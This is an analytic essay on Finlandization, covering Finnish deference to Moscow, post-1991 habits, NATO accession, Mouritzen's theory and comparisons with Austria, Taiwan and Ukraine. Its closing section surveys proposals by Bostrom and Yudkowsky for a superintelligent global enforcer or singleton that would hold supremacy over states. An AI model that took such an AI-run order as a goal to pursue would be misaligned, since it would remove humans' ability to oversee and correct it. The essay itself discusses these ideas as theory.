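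Finland had plenty of opinion polls that bear on the question, but historians on both sides of the argument have made little use of them. A state board began surveying attitudes to foreign policy and defence in the 1960s, and its successor has run a regular series since the 1970s. Littunen (1977), in *The development of public opinion on foreign policy since World War II*, could already look back over three decades. Aunesluoma and Rainio-Niemi (2016), in *Neutrality as Identity?*, cite the official series as evidence of popular support for neutrality but quote no percentages from it. Jakobson's claim, as Holmila and Ahonen report it, is an experienced observer's impression.

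Finnish opinion polls from the Cold War are hard to interpret. A Finn who told an interviewer in 1975 that the 1948 treaty was good for the country may have believed it, thought it the least bad arrangement, or given the answer that sounded respectable. Someone who saw no Soviet threat may have trusted Soviet leaders, or may have trusted Kekkonen to handle them. Kekkonen's approval ratings partly reflected the lack of anyone to compare him with, and respondents could promise to defend the country without having to act on it. The first polling board was also responsible for building support for neutrality and defence, so its polls measured the success of its own campaign.

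People have less reason to pretend in a secret ballot, and Kekkonen's narrow win in 1956, the large vote against him in 1968 and the National Coalition's success in 1979 all suggest that many voters did not share the official enthusiasm. What people bought, including *Hymy*, also suggests this. Holmila and Ahonen note that the books, films, consumer goods and holidays Finns wanted were nearly all Western. They also describe the publication of Paasikivi's diaries in 1985–86 as an important moment for ordinary readers, who found their own patriotism in them. The Soviet ambassador and President Koivisto had both tried to stop the diaries, but when they appeared Moscow did no more than protest.

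All this supports one of Jakobson's claims, that most Finns never came to admire the Soviet Union, but it does not show that they rejected the policy. Holmila and Ahonen themselves write that ordinary citizens mostly considered the policy pragmatic, that most Finns gradually stopped noticing its effect on their political life, and that many of the post-war generation still think Kekkonen was indispensable. By 1978 all six major parties supported him, and voters did not abandon those parties for doing so.

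The elite and the public may therefore have differed less in what they believed than in what they gained by praising the Soviet Union. Praising Soviet peace policy could help an ambitious civil servant in Helsinki build a career, but it did nothing for a shop assistant in Tampere. Many of the people who spoke most warmly about friendship may have believed in it no more than the general public did.

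### Neutrality as an identity

After 1991, Finnish leaders often described Cold War neutrality as a tool that had helped keep Finland out of the Soviet bloc and was easy to discard. Aunesluoma and Rainio-Niemi think this account was a product of the 1990s, when Finland wanted to show the European Union that it had been Western all along. They argue that neutrality had become part of how Finns saw themselves.

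The Finnish state deliberately taught its citizens to value neutrality. In 1960 the government appointed a committee to find out what attached citizens to their country and made them willing to defend it. The committee borrowed ideas from Sweden and especially Switzerland, and it named democracy and neutrality as the nation's core values. It thought Finns understood democracy well enough but needed educating about neutrality. From 1963 a permanent board with about 50 active members worked on schools, the press, trade unions and more than 40 voluntary associations. Left-wing opposition ended the board in the mid-1970s, and a body with a narrower remit took over much of its work.

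The Soviet reaction makes it unlikely that the identity the Finnish government taught was merely deference to Moscow. Soviet commentators complained that the Finnish idea of neutrality leaned to the West, and the Finnish Communist Party demanded the board's abolition. After 1968 the Soviet government stopped acknowledging Finland as neutral, but Finns kept insisting on that status, and officials from the two countries argued for years over the wording of joint statements. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the word "neutral" without reservations only in October 1989.

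The end of the Cold War provides a better test of whether neutrality was only a tactic. Finnish leaders strengthened neutrality as Soviet power weakened, when they should have begun dropping it if it had been only a tactic. In September 1990 Koivisto's government unilaterally declared that the military limits in the 1947 peace treaty had lost their meaning and that the references to Germany in the 1948 treaty were obsolete. It presented the result as fuller neutrality, and it moved towards European Union membership only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

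This argument is partly persuasive. Koivisto could not know in 1990 that the danger had passed, so caution explains some of his behaviour just as well as identity does. When policy changed in early 1992, a small group of politicians and officials narrowed neutrality to military non-alignment within a few months. The public seems to have been more attached to neutrality than its leaders were, since Finnish opinion stayed opposed to NATO membership for decades.

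People can come to believe in a policy they first adopted out of prudence, which makes Soviet influence on Finland hard for historians to measure. By 1985, many Finns would probably have chosen neutrality even if the Soviet Union had disappeared, but they might never have come to want it if they had not lived next to the Soviet Union.

### The case for the policy

Singleton wrote in 1981 that the word Finlandization belonged to mythology. Holmila and Ahonen place George Maude, who published a book on Finnish neutrality in 1976, and the American diplomat George Kennan among the observers who viewed Finland's situation with some sympathy. In 1992 the historian John Lukacs argued that events had vindicated Finland.

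Defenders of Finland's policy compare the country with what it could realistically have been. The three Baltic countries had lost their independence, and a mistake could have cost Finland its own for generations. Estonia could not recover the decades it lost, whereas Finland could recover most of what it gave up to stay independent. It could publish a book ten years late or join a Western organisation when the Soviet Union stopped objecting, and by 1995 it had done nearly everything it had put off.

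Finland moved away from Soviet control, though the word "Finlandization" also suggests a slide towards it. Finland got Porkkala back, the Communists lost votes, and Western markets opened one after another. Even the SKDL condemned the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and *Pravda* attacked the SKDL's leader for years because of it. People in Eastern Europe who lived under real Soviet control saw Finland's position as something to hope for.

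Singleton is less convincing when he treats Finland's outward calm as proof that its politics were healthy. He points out that the government called for troops to leave Afghanistan in 1980, but Finland abstained that January when the United Nations voted for their withdrawal. He also quotes without objection Kekkonen's 1960 slogan that "whoever is against Kekkonen is against friendship with the Soviet Union". By saying this to members of parliament, Kekkonen made opposition to himself look like a danger to the state.

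### The case against it

Walter Laqueur, the historian who did most to spread the term in English, held that Finland was neutral except towards the Soviet Union, the only country towards which its neutrality would have mattered. *A Nation on Its Knees*, Timo Vihavainen's 1991 history of the subject, concentrates on what Finns did to themselves. It describes, for example, how they came to teach that Finland's independence had been a gift from Lenin.

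The critics' best argument is that a country in Finland's position needs to know its neighbour better than anyone else does, and deference made honest knowledge unwelcome. Tauno Tiusanen, a professor of comparative economics, described how badly the Soviet economy was doing. Holmila and Ahonen count him among those who felt it best to leave Finland for their safety and professional integrity. Meanwhile, Finland sold up to a quarter of its exports to the Soviet Union. Paavo Väyrynen, a long-serving foreign minister, predicted in his 1988 doctoral dissertation that the conditions for Finnish neutrality would stay much the same. Shortly before the revolutions of 1989, the Foreign Ministry still expected a stable world of two blocs, and the Soviet withdrawal from the trade agreement a year later surprised Finnish policymakers and businessmen.

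Almost everyone else also failed to foresee the Soviet collapse, including governments that had never deferred to Moscow, so Finlandization can't fairly be blamed for all of Finland's surprise. But Finland had more contacts in the Soviet Union and more money at stake than most countries, and it appears to have been no better at predicting the collapse.

Defenders and critics are partly talking about different things, since the defence is strong on alliances, trade and the avoidance of war, and the criticism on parties, schoolbooks and public argument. They disagree directly over whether safety abroad required the damage at home. Paasikivi feared that it might. In October 1946 he wrote in his diary that he and his colleagues, forced to put up with lies, were "destroying the soul of our nation". Yet for more than a decade afterwards, Finland combined careful diplomacy with an outspoken press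 and came to no harm. This is good evidence that careful diplomacy did not require giving up an outspoken press, at least in the 1950s. It is less certain that the same balance would have held for another thirty years, with Soviet diplomats complaining about each article.

### One history

The figures on growth, trade and elections cannot show how Finland would have fared if it had been less restrained toward the Soviet Union. It might have been just as prosperous and had a freer press. It might have gone through a few more crises like that of 1958 and lost some exports, or it might have lost its independence.

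Even if Finland had acted more boldly without provoking a Soviet intervention, its record would have been easy to misread. If speaking and acting more freely had carried a 1 per cent chance of intervention each year, the chance of at least one intervention over the 41 years from the treaty to Gorbachev's visit would have been about 34 per cent, a grave risk for a country. But there would still have been about a two-in-three chance that nothing happened, and Finns would then be looking back on four decades of growth and free speech as proof that the Soviet Union had never been dangerous.

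## Comparisons with Finland after 1991 and with other states

The Soviet collapse in 1991 offers a test of why Finland showed restraint towards Moscow, because it removed much of the threat and left the Finns as they were. If they had held back only out of fear, their restraint should have ended soon afterwards. Continued restraint would mean they had other reasons too, such as habit, political advantage or a liking for the policy. The test is imperfect because Russia kept its nuclear weapons and the long border, and nobody in Helsinki knew how long it would stay weak.

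### Koivisto and the Baltic states

On 10 January 1991 President Koivisto told journalists that Finland would not take sides over Baltic independence, which Lithuania had declared the year before. He said Finland had de facto recognised the Baltic states as part of the Soviet Union, and that even economic aid might look like a political statement against Moscow. Three days later Soviet Interior Ministry troops seized the radio and television centre in Vilnius, killing 14 people and injuring 48. Koivisto went on calling the conflict an internal Soviet matter. Politiikasta's *Koivisto, January 1991, and Estonian-Finnish relations* says he expressed sympathy for the independence movements but told their leaders to negotiate on the basis of the Soviet constitution. This was an established line. Russi, a critic of both Koivisto and Kalevi Sorsa, writes in *About Recognition of Independence of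 Baltic States* that Sorsa had called the Baltic question a Soviet domestic issue as foreign minister in 1988.

Sweden's foreign minister, by contrast, sent his Soviet counterpart a personal letter of regret. The difference was small. In *In the Spirit of Perestroika*, Stöcker (2019) describes the Swedish government as cautious too, because it worried about its relations with Moscow and the credibility of its own neutrality. Sweden had also been one of very few Western countries to officially recognise the Soviet annexation, according to *Swedish political attitudes towards Baltic independence in the short twentieth century* (2016). Finland had never recognised it, and so had a stronger legal position than Sweden, but made less use of it. According to Finland 100, when Finland restored relations with the three Baltic states on 29 August 1991, it saw no need to recognise them again because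 its recognition from the 1920s still stood.

Koivisto's caution towards Moscow is easy to defend, because Soviet troops had just killed civilians and hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow that August. It is harder to defend his response at home when Claes Andersson, who chaired the newly formed Left Alliance, the heir to the Finnish Communists, criticised the Soviet action. Koivisto, a Social Democrat, wrote to reprimand Andersson and his party for interfering in an internal Soviet matter.

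Demonstrators in Helsinki demanded Koivisto's resignation. Politiikasta reports a judgement that Finns criticised him even more strongly than people in the Baltic countries did, which fits Max Jakobson's view that the elite deferred more than the public. But this happened eleven months before the Soviet Union ended, when the threat was weakening but not gone, so how Finnish leaders behaved afterwards is the better test.

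### What changed quickly and what did not

Within three months of the Soviet Union's end, Finland replaced the 1948 treaty and applied to join the European Union. By the summer of 1992, it had ordered 64 Hornet fighters from the United States. It joined NATO's Partnership for Peace, a cooperation programme for non-members, in May 1994 and the European Union in 1995. Möttölä, in *From Aspiration to Consummation and Transition*, finds it ironic that Finland gave up most of its neutrality so soon after the Soviet Union had finally recognised it.

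Finnish leaders were much more cautious in describing the change than in making it. They presented European Union membership to voters largely as a remedy for the depression. Arter argues that their main reason, which they left unstated, was security. Koivisto later wrote that he had expected the Union not to be indifferent to a member's security, even without a military commitment.

Finland also stayed out of NATO. For decades, its governments described their policy as military non-alignment with a credible national defence. In May 1996 Jakobson argued in a speech that NATO would expand eastwards and that Finland should consider joining, since it might otherwise end up in a grey zone without influence. President Martti Ahtisaari and the party leaders responded by restating the policy, and complained that talk about NATO gave foreigners the wrong impression of Finland.

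Few voters wanted to join NATO either. From 1998, the Finnish Business Association, EVA, regularly asked Finns whether Finland should join, and Yle commissioned polls after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022.

| Date | For joining NATO | Against |
|---|---|---|
| June 1996 | – | 70% |
| Autumn 1998 – autumn 2021 (EVA) | Never above 28% | – |
| 28 February 2022 (Yle) | 53% | 28% |
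| 9 May 2022 (Yle) | 76% | 12% |

The two pollsters' figures are not strictly comparable, and Arter also gives the February result as 56 per cent. But differences in wording could not explain why support roughly doubled between the autumn and the end of February. On 17 May parliament voted 188 to 8 to endorse an application, and Finland became a member on 4 April 2023.

### Why a greater danger produced less restraint

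After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, most Finns came to want NATO membership, even though Russian diplomats had long made clear that their main aim in Finland was to keep NATO away from the Finnish border. If Finns had stayed out of NATO simply because they feared Russia, the invasion should have made them more careful, since it showed that Russia would attack a neighbour.

Restraint makes sense only if it makes an attack less likely. At the end of 2021 Russia demanded that NATO take no new members, and in February 2022 it invaded Ukraine, which was not a member. A Finn could reasonably conclude that staying out of NATO gave little protection. In the small model of a state choosing its level of independence, the state has no reason to hold back if the risk is the same whatever it does.

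Russia's demand itself also mattered. President Sauli Niinistö said Finland had been voluntarily non-aligned, and that the Russian announcement denied it the right to decide. Before Russia made such an explicit demand, Finnish leaders could describe staying out of NATO as their own choice, and perhaps believe it. Finnish historians had reacted similarly in the 1970s, when they refused an open Soviet request to delete a fact from schoolbooks.

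In 2022 Finland could also turn to the West for protection, which no Western government had offered in 1958 or 1961. NATO members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and Britain signed a declaration on 11 May promising to help Finland while its application was pending.

Holmila and Ahonen see the support for NATO partly as a generational change, a kind of catharsis after the long dominance of politicians who had grown up under Kekkonen. That may explain why so few leaders resisted the change, but it cannot explain the timing, because the change came between autumn and February, too quickly for one generation to replace another.

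### Post-Finlandization

Post-Finlandization refers to the deferential habits towards Russia that persisted after the Soviet Union collapsed. Arter, in *From Finlandisation and post-Finlandisation to the end of Finlandisation*, sees these habits in Koivisto's Baltic policy, a naive faith in Russian democracy, a reluctance to notice Vladimir Putin's authoritarianism and aggression, and a foreign policy that politicians treated as beyond question. He suggests that the conservative leader Petteri Orpo may have coined the word in May 2022. But the Finnish analyst Pekka Virkki had already used it in *“Finlandization” was malignant for Finland and might be even worse for Ukraine*, before Finland applied to NATO.

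The strongest evidence is that senior politicians rebuked or distanced themselves from colleagues who spoke bluntly about Russia. In 2006 Heidi Hautala, a Green member of parliament, suggested at the Finnish parliament's centenary session that the Russian parliament had sunk back to its position under the Tsar. The speaker, Paavo Lipponen, called her remarks "boorish and baseless". A year later the defence minister, Jyri Häkämies, told an audience in Washington that Finland's three main security challenges were "Russia, Russia and Russia". The speech was milder than its reputation, because he also said it would be foolish to conclude that Russia would threaten Finland. The president and the prime minister nevertheless insisted that he was expressing only his personal view. In 2014, after Russia had intervened in eastern Ukraine, another speaker of parliament still considered the speech ill-judged.

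The director of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, which has links to parliament, said in 2022 that researchers there had softened their criticism of Russia because they feared for their funding. In 2014 a report on Russia's actions in Crimea and Ukraine went unpublished because its authors refused to remove the word "invasion". This resembles editors' self-censorship in the 1970s, but the feared punishment came from Finnish politicians, and the fear didn't depend on expecting Russia to react.

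The novelist Sofi Oksanen attributes much of Finlandization's persistence in Finland to language. In *A lion in a cage*, she argues that Estonians had to find new words for their recent history after 1991, while Finns kept the old ones. Journalists, including Finnish ones, wondered whether her first novel was "anti-Soviet", although it was published in 2003, twelve years after the Soviet Union dissolved. Before the 2015 election, the leaders of two major parties said on television that nobody could name Russia as a threat.

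Virkki gives more weight to people and money. Unlike Poland or the Baltic states, Finland had no change of regime to remove the old elite, so networks from Soviet times could continue in business. *Autopsy of Post-Finlandization* (Virkki 2026), the English edition of his book, covers 2000 to 2021 and has chapters on oligarchs, strategic corruption and money laundering. In the foreword, Pekka Kallioniemi gives the example of Nord Stream, the gas pipeline from Russia to Germany. Lipponen became a paid consultant to the project in 2008 and, in Kallioniemi's account, helped it through Finnish regulation.

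Nord Stream is weaker evidence of a specifically Finnish habit than it looks. Gerhard Schröder, a former German chancellor, did more for the pipeline than Lipponen did, and West Germany spent most of the Cold War in NATO. Cheap gas, well-paid posts and a sincere belief in trade could evidently produce the same behaviour in a country that had not been Finlandized.

FIIA's *Russia's embedded influence in Finland* (2026), by the institute's Sinikukka Saari, describes a mechanism that could work in either country. Embedded influence is the slow shaping of another state's surroundings through political, business and social ties that create dependence. Most of these ties are legitimate, but Russia mixes in manipulation and deceit. Drawing on more than two decades of evidence, including interviews with people involved in policy, Saari argues that embedded influence was often more effective in Finland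 than coercive operations. In one example of coercion, in autumn 2015, Russia suddenly let people from third countries without proper visas cross into Finland and Norway. Experts commissioned by the Finnish foreign ministry saw this as part of a Russian habit of creating a problem and then offering to manage it.

Saari's argument implies that Finlandization after 1991 could rest on commercial interest instead of fear. A Finn with a good Russian contract could avoid offending Russia simply because he wants to keep the contract.

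### Was it simply geography?

Möttölä's history suggests a less embarrassing explanation. Finnish strategy had always followed geography and opportunity, so Finland dropped a successful policy when its surroundings allowed something better. It kept some remnants of neutrality because it was still a small state beside a large one, events in Moscow were hard to read, and a mistake could have done serious harm. On this account, Finland's caution in the 1990s was sensible for much the same reasons as Paasikivi's had been.

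Sweden's case supports this view on NATO. Sweden had no treaty with Moscow and no leader like Kekkonen, but it also stayed out of NATO until it applied at the same time as Finland. Wieslander describes both countries as informal NATO allies by 2016 and attributes Sweden's reluctance to go further to domestic politics. Staying outside NATO cannot by itself be a symptom of post-Finlandization if a country that had never been Finlandized did the same.

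The explanation fits the years from 1999 to 2004 less well. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, when Russia was weak, and the Baltic states followed in 2004. The Baltic accessions showed that Russia would tolerate membership even for former Soviet republics, but Finnish policy did not change. Finns may have had good reasons, since many disliked NATO's bombing of Serbia and most thought their own army sufficient, but these were preferences that had little to do with the border.

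Geography is the weakest explanation for the treatment of Hautala and Häkämies. Estonia also borders Russia, and its politicians spoke far more freely even before they had NATO's protection. The comparison is not exact, because they also had fresh memories of occupation. Still, it is hard to see how a speech in Washington could have endangered Finland when many speeches in Tallinn had not provoked an attack on Estonia.

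Critics can also stretch the idea of post-Finlandization to cover any cautious remark about Russia. In *Se on ihan vihoviimeinen juttu*, an article in the weekly *Suomen Kuvalehti*, Hemmilä (2026) writes that the term has been a popular way to attack opponents since the Cold War, and reports that the historian Vesa Vares would not apply it to present-day politics. A fair conclusion is that Finland's alliances after 1991 need no special explanation, but its leaders' habit of scolding people who criticised Russia probably does.

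### Mouritzen's general theory

The Danish political scientist Hans Mouritzen had already thought about why such habits last. His 1988 dissertation, *Finlandization: Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Politics*, treats Finland's policy as one example of what any weak state might do. It discusses Finland itself only briefly, and the cases Mouritzen studied were Denmark from 1935 until Germany occupied it in April 1940, occupied Denmark until its government resigned in August 1943, and Sweden from 1940 to 1943.

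He started from the American scholar James Rosenau, who had sorted states by the changes they respond to. In Rosenau's scheme an acquiescent state responds to changes abroad and ignores those at home. Mouritzen wanted to stress that leaders do this deliberately, so he called it "adaptive acquiescence". Spång (1992), in *Hans Mouritzen*, a review of the book, lists its four conditions:

- The regime is under outside pressure that threatens its basic values.
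- It adapts, which means it still has some freedom to choose.
- Its concessions damage values it has publicly declared.
- It accepts this in order to preserve values it considers more fundamental.

The regime gains nothing new from the exchange and only limits its losses. In an ordinary bargain, by contrast, a country gains something, such as access to a market in return for accepting trade rules. The regime also differs from a puppet government, which has no values of its own to protect.

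Concessions are the main strategy, but a regime can try to keep them small. It can avoid committing itself to either side, promote détente, or build up a counterweight, such as an army or popular support. Mouritzen also describes a "bastion" strategy, in which the regime ties several values together into one principle and declares that it cannot give up any part of it. It does this to avoid what he calls the slope of concessions, where each one leads the stronger side to expect another.

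Mouritzen tested seven hypotheses about what makes such a policy change and found that the balance of power mattered most. The weaker state accommodated the stronger one more as the stronger one gained power, as he had expected, but did not become less accommodating at the same rate when the stronger one lost power. As Germany weakened, for example, Sweden was slow to stop letting German soldiers on leave cross its territory, partly because it was negotiating a trade agreement with the Western Allies and did not want to seem to be giving in to them instead. The Danish government feared that the Germans, whose army was already in the country, would find a firmer policy humiliating and do something desperate.

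In another review, *Hans Mouritzen*, Underdal (1991) counts eighteen kinds of inertia in the book, including settled beliefs, institutions and vested interests. Some stabilise any policy, and others only acquiescence. Spång notes that inertia can delay a change but cannot start one. Finland after 1991 fits this quite well, since it moved quickly where the new balance of power offered an obvious gain and lagged where beliefs and careers depended on the old policy.

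Other parts of the theory fit Finland badly. Mouritzen found that as international tension rises, the stronger state's demands become more precise. But in 1961, at the height of the Berlin crisis, Moscow left the Finns to guess what would satisfy it. He also found that tension matters much less than the balance of power. But in 2022 Finland changed its mind four days into a war, before anyone could know that Russia would do badly in it. Mouritzen could answer that Finland was no longer an acquiescent state by then.

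Both reviewers had doubts about the concepts. Spång thought that occupied Denmark had already lost most of its ability to resist outside influence. Mouritzen ranks that ability among the highest values, so Denmark would be an odd example of preserving the essentials. Underdal asked whether a regime chooses a pattern of acquiescence or whether it emerges from many small decisions. Finnish newspapers and schoolbooks suggest that much of it emerges in this way.

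Denmark's record before 1940 shows that deference is not a reliable way to stay safe. Denmark was the only Nordic country to accept the non-aggression pact that Hitler offered in 1939. Germany invaded less than a year later, mainly because it wanted Danish airfields for its attack on Norway, and Danish conduct towards Germany had little to do with the decision.

### Austria

Austria's formal position resembled Finland's. It was a small Western democracy on the edge of the Soviet bloc and stayed out of NATO. The Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France occupied it from 1945 to 1955, and the Soviet Union withdrew its troops on the understanding that Austria would become neutral. Austria's parliament then wrote permanent neutrality into constitutional law.

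Austrian neutrality was also a concession to Moscow, but Austria had no duty to fight beside Soviet troops or consult Moscow about threats. When Soviet forces crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, Austria took in about 180,000 refugees, while Finland abstained at the United Nations.

Several differences could explain this. Austria had no border with the Soviet Union, and Western governments had a direct stake in it as former occupying powers. Its Communist Party was weak and lost its last seats in parliament in 1959, a year after the Finnish Communists' alliance had become the largest group in Finland's parliament. An Austrian president therefore had no pro-Soviet party to satisfy and little chance of keeping rivals out of office by citing Soviet displeasure. The case suggests that a neighbour of the Soviet bloc could make a lasting concession on alliances without also making concessions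 in domestic politics.

### Taiwan

In *How the Finlandization of Taiwan Benefits US Security* (2010), the political scientist Bruce Gilley proposed Finlandization as a policy for Taiwan. He argued that Taiwan was much like Finland in the late 1940s, a small state with full control of its internal affairs and cultural and historical ties to a neighbouring superpower. Under his proposal, Taiwan would become neutral instead of remaining an American strategic ally, and would not try to undermine Communist rule in China. In return, Beijing would drop its military threats and let Taiwan into more international organisations.

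Chang, a Taiwanese official, replied in *Taipei Is Not Helsinki* that the comparison was wrong from the start. He pointed to six decades of alliance with the United States, new arms deals in 2008 and 2010, and the Chinese missiles aimed across the strait. He also cited Taiwan's admission as an observer to the World Health Assembly in 2009 as a success of confident diplomacy. Gilley answered, correctly, that Taiwan had got in only because Beijing agreed. The invitations stopped after Taiwanese voters elected a president from the more independence-minded party in 2016.

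Mouritzen replied that Gilley was too optimistic. He wrote that Finlandization is rare because it requires resignation from the weak state and unusual restraint from the strong one, which must resist the temptation to install a puppet government. Among other safeguards, he wrote that the weak state's leaders should keep repeating their commitment to its core values, as Kekkonen did in 1960 when he told Khrushchev that Finland would remain a Scandinavian democracy even if the rest of Europe went communist. He added that a civil society attached to democracy makes such statements credible, and that a leader with nationalist credentials is best placed to make them.

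His other two requirements are less attractive. Only a few top politicians should know what is going on, and the media may have to act as "co-diplomats". Mouritzen presents these practices as part of the technique, though Finnish critics regard them as the damage. Finland's newspapers were outspoken in the 1950s, which gives some reason to doubt that a compliant press is necessary.

*The Difficult Art of Finlandization* (2010), from Mouritzen's institute, DIIS, summarises his main objection, which was that no small power voluntarily gives up a reasonable alliance and that Taiwan would choose Finlandization only if the United States withdrew from Asia. Gilley partly agreed. He thought Finland's arrangement had depended on an implicit threat of NATO support, and that Taiwan would also need an implicit American promise. If so, the weak state needs a protector strong enough to make the dominant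 power hesitate, but must not formally ally with that protector.

Neither man solved the problem that the Soviet Union recognised Finland as an independent state, while China claims Taiwan as its own territory. Beijing therefore most wants to end the de facto independence that Taiwan would most want to preserve.

### Ukraine

In February 2014 Zbigniew Brzezinski, a former US national security adviser, proposed a "Finland option" for Ukraine in the *Financial Times*. Henry Kissinger, who had held the same office, made a similar proposal in the *Washington Post* on 5 March. He wanted Ukraine to be fiercely independent and tied to the West but to avoid institutional hostility towards Russia. In February 2022, with Russian troops massed on the border, journalists reported that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, had suggested the idea again, but he denied it.

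Finns objected almost as firmly as Ukrainians did. Two retired Finnish diplomats, Jaakko Iloniemi and René Nyberg, argued in 2014 that Finland's political culture came from seven centuries under Sweden, and that Ukraine's history was different. Two days before the 2022 invasion, Alexander Stubb, a former prime minister, told Swedish radio that having another country influence your domestic politics was about the last thing to wish on anyone. Oksanen complained that the people recommending Finland's example had not asked Finns what they thought of it.

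Holmila and Ahonen point out that Brzezinski and Kissinger were thinking about foreign policy, while Finns remembered what Finlandization had done to politics at home. Ukrainians had even more reason to care about its domestic effects. In Virkki's account, the protesters who brought down President Viktor Yanukovych in 2014 were fighting a corrupt system that Russia wanted to preserve. A settlement that gave Russia a say in who governed would have restored much of the system they had just overthrown.

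Ukraine had also already tried non-alignment, one part of the Finnish option. A law its parliament adopted in 2010 ruled out joining any military bloc and was still in force when Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Defenders of the Finnish option can reply that Moscow feared a change of course after Yanukovych fell. If so, formal non-alignment was not enough for Russia, which also wanted a friendly government, as the Soviet Union did in Finland in 1958.

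Holmila and Ahonen still draw some lessons from Finland, arguing that Ukraine should turn its military successes into a stronger negotiating position, as Finland did after 1944. They think the hatred caused by the war makes a Finlandized Ukraine unlikely for now. They worry more about the 2040s and 2050s, when people who don't remember the war will be in charge, as happened in Finland around 1970.

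Politicians elsewhere have again used "Finlandization" as a warning. President Joe Biden said in 2022 and 2023 that Putin had wanted to Finlandize NATO and would get a NATO-ized Finland instead.

### Unique or general?

Arter treats Finlandization as distinctively Finnish and tied to the country's post-war history, so it cannot serve as a model for other states. Mouritzen regards it as a general pattern and has continued to apply it. His *Grænser for handlefrihed* (2022) examines cases in which stronger powers disciplined Scandinavian governments. In DIIS's *The prospects of small states in the Age of Trump*, he expects small states in a Russian sphere of interest to face Finlandization at best and a puppet regime at worst.

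Arter and Mouritzen disagree less than they seem to, because Arter is mainly rejecting a prescription and Mouritzen is offering an explanation. Arter's own definition, a small state that anticipates a great power's adverse reactions, would fit Denmark in 1939 with little change. But Mouritzen's evidence for a general theory is thin. He had three cases, two of them from the same country, and in all three the stronger power was Nazi Germany. He proposed Finland as a further example but did not test the theory on it.

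The cases do differ in ways that probably mattered.

| Case | Costly resistance beforehand | Dominant power's aim | Alternative patron | Allies inside the country | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 1948–1991 | Two wars | A buffer and friendly leaders | Economic help only | Large Communist party; rivals competing for Soviet favour | Independence, with restraint at home |
| Baltic states, 1939–1940 | None | Bases, then annexation | None | Few | Annexation |
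| Denmark, 1935–1940 | None | A route to Norway | None | Few | Occupation |
| Sweden, 1940–1943 | None | Transit and iron ore | None at first, later the Allies | Few | Independence; slow withdrawal of concessions |
| Austria, 1955–1991 | None | A neutral zone | Western powers, informally | Few | Independence, with freer speech |
| Taiwan since 2010 | Civil war | Unification | United States | Divided parties | No Finlandization |
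| Ukraine, 2010–2014 | None | A say in policy and government | No firm commitment | Strong, up to the president | Invasion |

Whether deference works seems to depend mostly on what the dominant power wants. It worked when the stronger state wanted something the weaker one could give and still exist, such as transit rights or a promise to stay out of alliances, but failed when the stronger state wanted the territory. People also tend to reserve the word Finlandization for states that survived, which makes deference look safer than it is. The Baltic governments granted Stalin's demands in 1939, but they are rarely called Finlandized because the Soviet Union annexed their countries a year later.

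Sweden and Austria kept their independence without a record of heavy armed resistance, so such a record was not essential. Finland may have needed one, because its two wars with the Soviet Union probably helped persuade Stalin to settle for a buffer there. Resistance would then have worked by changing the dominant power's aim, so the effects of resistance and of that aim are difficult to separate with so few cases.

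How much a weak state defers to a dominant power depends on how firmly another power supports it. American support for Taiwan is strong enough that Taiwan need not defer to China, and Finland likewise did not defer to Russia once NATO membership was within reach. A vaguer Western interest, like the one that protected Austria, leaves the weak state deferring on alliances but makes it riskier for the dominant power to demand more.

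A dominant power's allies inside a country help explain how far deference to it spreads there. Austria and Finland both gave up alliances, but in Finland politicians could win office by being closer to Moscow than their rivals. Ukraine before 2014 had even more people with an interest in Russian favour, including its president. If enough people in a country gain from involving a foreign power, that power can end up influencing cabinets and schoolbooks even if it is content with neutrality.

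## Proposals for a superintelligent enforcer that leaves states in place

Every dominant power in these comparisons was a state run by people. Since 2001, several writers on AI have described another kind, a superintelligent global enforcer. Nobody has built one, and the arguments for and against it rest on theory about what a machine far more capable than humans could do and what goals it would have.

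The designs differ most in who would control the enforcer: one state, a coalition of states, or the AI system itself, acting on goals that people gave it and can no longer change. A country that wanted a limit relaxed would have to persuade whichever of these controlled the enforcer.

### The danger an enforcer would prevent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the fullest argument for global policing in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asks what would happen if somebody discovered an easy way to cause mass destruction, such as a nuclear weapon that anyone could build from glass, metal and batteries. He thinks that more than one person in a million might use such a weapon whatever the punishment. Among eight billion people, that would be more than 8,000 attackers, and civilization could not survive if each destroyed a city.

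Milder remedies would do little against such an invention. Governments cannot take batteries out of circulation, and someone can rediscover whatever they censor. Bostrom estimates that even halving the number of potential attackers would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many people each attacker could kill. Suppose the invention lets one person kill anywhere from a million people to all eight billion, with every tenfold step equally likely. That range covers about 3.9 tenfold steps, and halving the number of attackers offsets only 0.3 of a step, so it would save civilization in about 8 per cent of cases.

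Bostrom concludes that a vulnerable world would need two things it now lacks. States would have to be able to stop almost anyone from preparing an act of mass destruction. The world would also need governance strong enough to restrain states, because a government that watches its own citizens perfectly may still have reason to strike another country first. (He remarks that this would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.)

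To show what intensive policing might look like, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI programs flag suspicious activity, and human officers decide whether to question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. States would run the system, and the AI would only sort the recordings.

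Bostrom's paper gives a reason for such policing but deliberately leaves most of the drawbacks aside, so it does not claim that the policing would be worth having overall. A critique, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, points out that a dangerous technology can have several antidotes. Governments could fight bioterrorism by watching laboratories, but cheap vaccines and better protective equipment would also work. Bostrom answers that destruction may keep its advantage over protection however far technology advances. The policing could never stop if he is right, but it might be needed only until the defences arrive if his critic is.

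### An AI system in control

An earlier paper, *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), calls the general idea a "singleton", meaning a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine would all qualify. Bostrom thought a machine might make itself "virtually undetectable" in daily life and enforce only a few background conditions, such as security. States under it could keep their parliaments and borders, but only because the machine allowed it.

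Four years before that paper, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a machine of this kind in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He called it the Sysop, short for system operator, and pictured it as one operating system for the whole Solar System. He arrived at it by considering a future of many independent communities, each run by its own AI. He reasoned that if attack is easier than defence, one aggressive AI would sooner or later conquer everyone who lacks protection, but if defence is easier, nobody could rescue the inhabitants of a community whose rulers torture them.

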